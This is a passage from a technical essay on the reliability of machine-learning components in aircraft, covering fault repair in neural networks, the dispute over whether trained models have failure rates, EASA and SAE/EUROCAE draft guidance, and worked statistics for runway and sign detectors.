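The percentages are not directly comparable because the studies covered different software. Zhang and colleagues studied bugs inside the frameworks, while Islam and colleagues excluded the framework developers' own repositories to focus on the agents that other people built. Shah and colleagues included both frameworks and applications.

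The figures also don't measure how often the language model itself is at fault. Zhang and colleagues excluded cases in which the code worked as intended but the agent failed at its task, for example because the model invented something. Crashes made up 54 per cent of the symptoms they recorded, and 60.6 per cent of the effects that Islam and colleagues found on Stack Overflow. People notice and report crashes, but they may never report a wrong answer that looks plausible.

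### Whether a repair removes the fault

Whether a correction removes a fault can depend on where the analyst places the fault, as an example from Zhang and colleagues shows. The AutoGen framework sent several system messages, which are standing instructions, to the model Gemini 2.0 Flash, which responded only to the last one. The developers changed AutoGen to merge the messages before sending them to Gemini models. This removed the fault if it was the assumption in AutoGen that every model handles several system messages, but if the fault was in Gemini, it is still there and AutoGen only avoids activating it.

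A test would help to show whether a correction works, but only 47 per cent of corrections in the part of the frameworks that deals with models included one.

Repairs to trained models are harder to confirm, because two runs of the same training program can produce different models. A developer who trains a model once before a change and once afterwards can easily mistake a chance improvement for a repair. Jahangirova and colleagues tried to reproduce 29 realistic cases from one collection, running the faulty and repaired versions 20 times each. Twelve behaved as reported. In nine others the repair made no statistically significant difference, in two the repaired version performed worse, and the remaining six had technical problems.

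A model can improve overall and still fail on inputs it used to handle correctly. Suppose the runway detector misses 200 of 10,000 test runways, and a version retrained with more hazy images misses 150. Its accuracy has risen from 98 to 98.5 per cent. But if the old version found 40 of those 150 runways, the retraining has fixed 90 misses and created 40 new ones. Jahangirova and colleagues compared overall performance where the problem was not a crash, and Humbatova, Kim and colleagues used average accuracy in their search for alternative repairs. Neither measure would show the 40 new misses.

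Engineers could instead edit the parameters directly to correct one result. In the simplified detector, suppose they want to raise the score of a runway image x from 0.42 to 0.52. The smallest change to the weights that does this is

Δw = 0.10 × x / (x · x)

where x · x is the sum of the squared pixel values. The same edit changes the score of any other image z by

0.10 × (x · z) / (x · x)

If z shows a taxiway that looks much like the runway, the fraction might be 0.8. The taxiway's score would then rise by 0.08, perhaps from 0.45 to 0.53, and the detector would draw a box around it, so the edit that fixed the missed runway would also cause a false alarm. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.4 would have a similar drawback, because the detector would also draw every other box that scores between those values.

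A deep network is not a simple sum, so an edit to one may be more selective, but its parameters also affect its output on many images. To find out whether a repair has removed a fault or moved it, engineers need to run the old and new versions on the same images and list every runway that only the old version finds and every false alarm that only the new one gives.

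## Can a trained model have a failure rate?

Retraining the runway detector may make it miss fewer runways, but it will still miss some, and the engineers who assess the landing system need to know how often. They would use a failure rate to describe how often a camera breaks down. Safety engineers disagree about whether a frozen network can have a failure rate, and they disagreed about ordinary software long before anyone proposed neural networks for aircraft.

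### The older dispute over software

The argument against a failure rate is that software does not wear out, so copies of a program do not stop working one by one, as cameras do. If the program is wrong, every copy has been wrong since somebody wrote it. One could still ask how likely the programmers were to make a mistake, but the answer would not be a rate per hour.

The main standards tend to support this view. Pai notes that the guidelines for airborne software and programmable hardware deliberately avoid failure probabilities, and IEC 61508 generally does the same for systematic failures.

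The argument for a failure rate is that a program's failures depend on the inputs it receives. The heating controller's averaging routine is wrong exactly as often as a sensor is missing, and nobody can predict when that will be. Reliability researchers call the mix of inputs that a program receives in use its "operational profile". They often express the failure rate as a probability of failure on demand, the chance that the program gets the next request wrong.

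This number depends on how often the sensors drop out. In a damp cellar where they drop out ten times as often, the same routine would be wrong ten times as often. One could object that the number therefore describes the sensors and not the program, but a camera's failure rate also depends on heat and vibration, and engineers quote it for stated conditions.

But software failure rates depend much more on operating conditions than hardware failure rates do. A hotter compartment might double a camera's failure rate. The flap software with the undersized counter never fails at an airline that switches its aircraft off every week, and always fails at one that leaves the power on for 200 days. A failure rate measured at the first airline would therefore not predict failures at the second.

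So a program has a failure rate only in a particular use. The first side is right that applying the rate from one use to another can be badly misleading. The second side is right that failures in a given use have a frequency, whether or not anything wears out.

### EASA's position on models

The dispute came up again when a joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE began writing a standard for machine learning in aircraft. In August 2023 Pai, prompted by a committee discussion, asked a mailing list of safety engineers whether a trained model has failure modes (distinct ways of failing) and failure rates (*Machine learning failure modes and failure rates*, 2023). Opinions on the committee had split much as they had over conventional software.

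EASA had recently proposed a second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, which sets out what the agency expects from manufacturers. According to Pai, EASA accepted in the draft that models can have failure modes and failure rates. Pai thought this contradicted EASA's position that software has neither.

Pai's criticism is fair if models are treated differently because they are thought to behave randomly, since a frozen network does not. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who all work for aerospace manufacturers, describe the outputs of such models as "neither random nor unpredictable" in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. If the randomness comes from the inputs, ordinary software has it too.

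EASA could defend the difference on practical grounds. Developers knowingly install models that give some wrong outputs, whereas programmers correct the dangerous faults they know about. The runway detector's miss rate of about 3 in 100 is easy to measure, and leaving it out of the safety assessment would be strange. A regulator could therefore ask for a rate for models but not for conventional software without claiming that the two differ in kind.

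EASA published the final version of the second issue in March 2024. Pai reports that in it, EASA proposes relating numerical safety targets to measures of a model's performance but does not make clear how to get from one to the other. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that EASA also asks developers to put a numerical bound on how well a model will generalise to unseen inputs.

EASA (2026) published a proposed third issue on 3 June 2026 and invited comments until 12 August. It extends the guidance to systems that may operate with no human present. EASA (2026) also wrote a paper for a conference of civil aviation authorities that September, listing questions that regulators could ask manufacturers. One is how the test evidence for a model is linked to the safety assessment. The paper does not mention failure rates.

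### The draft aviation standard

The committee's standard will be ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. According to *WG-114*, EUROCAE's web page for its working group, it was still a draft in late October 2026, with a target publication date of 31 December. The committee had earlier aimed for June. SAE's first ballot on the text, which closed in April 2025, produced about 1,800 comments.

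SAE and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA, describes the committee's seventh draft. It states that a deployed model "is software" and is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. The draft treats only the supporting hardware, such as sensors and graphics processors, as random. This sounds like the traditional objection to failure rates, but the same slide describes safety in machine learning as "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance".

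The two statements are compatible if "correct" means that the model meets its performance requirements. The detector that had to find 97 per cent of test runways and found 98 per cent would then be correct software, but the engineers designing the guidance system would still have to allow for its misses. Classifying the model as software settles how to approve it, but doesn't give those engineers a figure for how often it will miss a runway.

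The committee has not always described models consistently. The slides put them in the same category as other software, while EUROCAE's web page describes AI systems as having "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities", "unlike other avionics software". A manufacturer could reasonably draw opposite conclusions about failure rates from the two descriptions.

The first issue covers only models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service. It also excludes the most critical uses. According to the glossary of The Air Current, an aviation news outlet, aviation grades the rigour of development from level A, for functions whose failure could be catastrophic, to level E, for those whose failure would not affect safety. The draft goes no higher than level C, which normally corresponds to major failure conditions and a limit of about 10⁻⁵ per flight hour.

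Regulators have been just as cautious. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will at first exclude models from level A and B items. The FAA has worked through an early case with Collins Aerospace, whose small neural network recommends a cruising altitude. That function is at level D, and the pilot can ignore the advice. Starting with such uses reduces the damage that a mistaken failure rate would do, but it does not resolve the dispute.

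### From a safety target to a miss rate

Pai's 2025 paper shows how a manufacturer might connect the two kinds of number. Its example is the braking system that uses a network to detect No Entry signs while an aircraft is taxiing. Pai considers only the system's warning to the pilots. A missing or false warning is a minor failure condition, because the pilots should see the sign themselves, and the guidance Pai uses allows such a condition 10⁻³ times per flight hour. Pai divides this rate among the components and allows the sign detector to miss a sign in 2 × 10⁻⁴ of taxi operations, or 1 in 5,000.

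The detector needs the network to find the sign in at least six of 12 images, so it fails if the network misses seven or more. If the network misses each image with probability p, and the misses are independent, then

P(detector fails) = the sum, from m = 7 to 12, of C(12, m) × pᵐ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ᵐ

C(12, m) is the number of ways to choose m images out of 12. With p = 0.1, the term for seven misses is 792 × 0.1⁷ × 0.9⁵, or about 4.7 × 10⁻⁵. The other terms bring the total to 5.0 × 10⁻⁵, a quarter of the budget. The detector reaches the full budget when p is about 0.124. Pai therefore requires the network to miss no more than one image in ten, which is an easy target for a safety system.

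Developers also have to show that the miss rate in their test is close to the true one. Pai allows a difference of ε = 0.012, half the gap between 0.1 and 0.124, and a probability of at most δ = 0.001 that the real difference is larger. A standard result called Hoeffding's inequality then gives the number of test images:

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²) = ln(2,000) / (2 × 0.012²) ≈ 26,400

The images have to be independent and representative of those the network will receive in service. The number of images needed rises steeply as the tolerance shrinks, and a tolerance of 0.001 would require about 3.8 million.

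The assumption that the 12 results are independent is weak. The system has to detect a sign from no more than 85 metres away, at a taxiing speed of up to 30 knots. At that speed, a pilot who takes three seconds to react and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs about 66 metres to stop. That leaves a little over a second for detection, so the 12 images show almost the same scene. If glare hides the sign in one image, it probably hides it in the others. In the extreme case where all 12 results always agree, the detector fails whenever the network misses one image, so its failure probability is 0.1, or 500 times the budget.

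Pai accepts that the images are not independent, but replies that the calculation only sets requirements, and that manufacturers would have to check the finished detector against them by testing it on realistic sequences of images. Pai also argues that random misses lie between the best case, where the network is always right, and the worst, where it is consistently wrong, and that the requirements are therefore the minimum necessary.

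This reply works for the requirement on the whole detector, because a test on real taxi operations needs no assumption about how misses are spread. It works less well for the limit of 0.1 on the network, because a network could meet that limit and still leave the detector far short of its requirement. The limit is still useful for rejecting a poor network early.

### Misses in a row

The runway detector has the same problem, with more extreme numbers. Suppose a much better version misses 1 runway image in 1,000 and processes 10 images a second. It would process 36,000 images an hour and miss 36 of them. If every miss counted as a failure of the landing system, the detector would be too unreliable to use.

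A single missing box may not matter, because an aircraft moves predictably over a tenth of a second. Suppose the guidance system can tolerate four missing boxes in a row but not five. If the misses are independent, the probability that the detector misses five particular images is 0.001⁵, or 10⁻¹⁵.

Now suppose that the detector misses every image taken in fog and no others, and that each patch of fog lasts 36 seconds. Once it has missed one image, it will almost certainly miss the next four, so the probability of missing five particular images is close to 0.001.

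| | Independent misses | Misses in 36-second patches of fog |
|---|---|---|
| Misses per hour, on average | 36 | 36 |
| Probability of missing five particular images | 10⁻¹⁵ | About 10⁻³ |
| Gaps of five or more images per hour | About 4 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.1 |

The two detectors would have the same score on a test set of unrelated single images, but in service the second would lose the runway more than a billion times as often. To distinguish them, developers have to test on continuous recordings of approaches and measure how long each gap in detection lasts.

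Scattered misses and misses in fog also need different remedies. Waiting for a few more images deals with scattered misses, but in fog it wastes time, and the aircraft needs a sensor that does not depend on visibility.

The number of misses per flight hour also depends on how long the detector is in use. Bougacha and colleagues set their detector's range at 6,000 to 280 metres before the runway, which an airliner at 70 metres per second covers in about 82 seconds. The detector would process about 820 images in that time and average 0.8 misses. On a two-hour flight with one landing, that is about 0.4 misses per flight hour, compared with 36 per hour of continuous use. Only the smaller figure is comparable with the FAA's limits, which are averages over the whole flight.

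### How much testing a target takes

Suppose the detector passes n independent trials without a single failure. Its true failure probability p may still be above zero. The chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, and the largest p that keeps this chance at 5 per cent or more satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

Engineers can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the failure probability is below about 3/n. A single failure during the test would raise the bound to about 4.7/n. The table shows how much failure-free testing different targets require.

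| Target | Failure-free testing needed |
|---|---|
| Pai's sign detector: 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi operation | 15,000 taxi operations |
| Major failure condition: 10⁻⁵ per flight hour | 300,000 flight hours |
| Hazardous failure condition: 10⁻⁷ per flight hour | 30 million flight hours |
| Catastrophic failure condition: 10⁻⁹ per flight hour | 3 billion flight hours |

A hundred aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year would complete the test for a major condition in one year. A thousand such aircraft would need a thousand years to complete the test for a catastrophic condition, and any change to the software would restart the test.

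The best argument for keeping failure rates out of software standards is probably that nobody can measure them at the level the most critical functions require, even if programs in use do have them. This applies equally to neural networks and hand-written programs. Engineers can at least review hand-written code against its requirements, which is much harder to do with millions of learned parameters.

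Simulation can produce approaches far faster than real aircraft can, but a simulated approach is good evidence only if the detector would do equally well on the real one. A billion successful approaches in the simulator X-Plane would not have shown that the detector trained on X-Plane images did poorly on images from other sources.

Test images are not all independent trials. Ten thousand images from one approach are closer to one trial than to ten thousand, because they show the same runway in the same light. Separate approaches to one airport also share the runway. If a detector worked at every one of the 130 or so airports that Bougacha and colleagues kept out of training, and those airports were a random sample of the ones an airline uses, the 3/n rule would still give an upper bound of 2.3 per cent on the share of the airline's airports where the detector fails. More images of the same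 130 airports would not lower that bound.

### An AI system that steers along the runway

An FAA-sponsored report, *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026), shows how these difficulties would affect a critical system. It describes a hypothetical system that keeps an aircraft on the runway's centreline after touchdown. The system has three cameras, each with its own perception unit, in which a neural network estimates how far the aircraft is from the centreline and the angle between them. A flight management system combines the three results. The report does not represent FAA policy.

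The safety assessment lists failure conditions at three levels:

| Level | No output | Wrong output |
|---|---|---|
| Whole system | Loss of steering along the runway | Incorrect steering |
| The three perception units together | Loss of the correction data | Dangerously misleading correction data |
| Neural network | A filter rejects unfamiliar images, so the network produces nothing | Noise or distortion that was absent from the training images makes the result wrong |

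Paul and colleagues rate the four conditions in the upper two rows as catastrophic. They assign no severity or rate to the two conditions at network level. By the FAA's definition, those two are causes of failure conditions rather than failure conditions themselves.

The usual way to meet a limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour is redundancy. If three redundant units lost their output independently, each could do so once in 1,000 hours and the system would still meet the limit, because 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ is 10⁻⁹. About 3,000 hours of failure-free testing would support that rate for one unit. But the three rates can't simply be multiplied if one cause affects all three units.

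The filter, for example, is meant to protect the network from images unlike those in its training data, and Paul and colleagues give changes to a sensor or its calibration as a possible source of such images. If mechanics install the same camera update on all three units, all three filters may start rejecting every image. The filters would be working as intended, but the aircraft would have no correction data. How often this happens depends on how often airlines update their cameras, which testing with the old cameras would not reveal.

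Darkness is another possible common cause. The report uses an existing network trained on about 179,000 simulated images of one runway in the morning, in the afternoon, at night and under cloud. Its average loss, which combines the squared errors of its two outputs, was 15.7 at night and between 2.7 and 3.7 in the other three conditions. If all three units used this network, they would all be less accurate at night.

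The overall average loss depends heavily on the mix of conditions. About a quarter of the test images show the runway at night, which gives an average of about 6.4. For an airline that made half its landings at night, the same network would have an average of about 9.5. Neither average is a failure rate, because neither measures how often the estimate is wrong enough to steer the aircraft off the runway. A network with many small prediction errors could have the same average as one with a few very large ones.

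### A failure rate that engineers could use

A prediction error rate can serve as a failure rate if the developers specify what they counted and under what conditions. For the runway detector, an adequate statement might be:

> With a threshold of 0.5, version 4 of the detector leaves the guidance system without a usable box for half a second or longer in fewer than 1 approach in 1,000. This bound has a confidence level of 95 per cent, based on 3,000 independent approaches in which no such gap occurred. The figure applies to daytime approaches in good weather, at airports represented in the test.

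The statement must include the version and the threshold because retraining the network or changing the threshold produces a detector with a different failure rate. "A usable box" defines how accurate an output must be, so a box around a nearby road counts as a failure. The half-second limit is based on what the guidance system can tolerate, so the failures counted are events that matter to the detector's user rather than individual wrong images.

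Counting approaches instead of images avoids most of the trouble with consecutive misses, because a run of misses spoils one approach whether it is long or short. The approaches must still be independent, and 100 landings at each of 30 airports would not be. The evidence also covers only the conditions in which it was collected, so an airline that starts landing at night would need new evidence even if nobody had changed the detector.

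Engineers can then convert the figure to a rate per flight hour. On two-hour flights with one approach each, 1 failure in 1,000 approaches is 5 × 10⁻⁴ per flight hour. If losing guidance is a major failure condition, with a limit of 10⁻⁵ per flight hour, the detector's failure rate is 50 times the limit, so it can't be the only source of guidance. With satellite navigation as a backup, the system could meet the limit if the backup were unavailable in no more than 1 in 50 of the approaches where the detector fails. The engineers would have to establish that figure for those approaches, because a backup that is usually available could still fail for the same reason as the detector.
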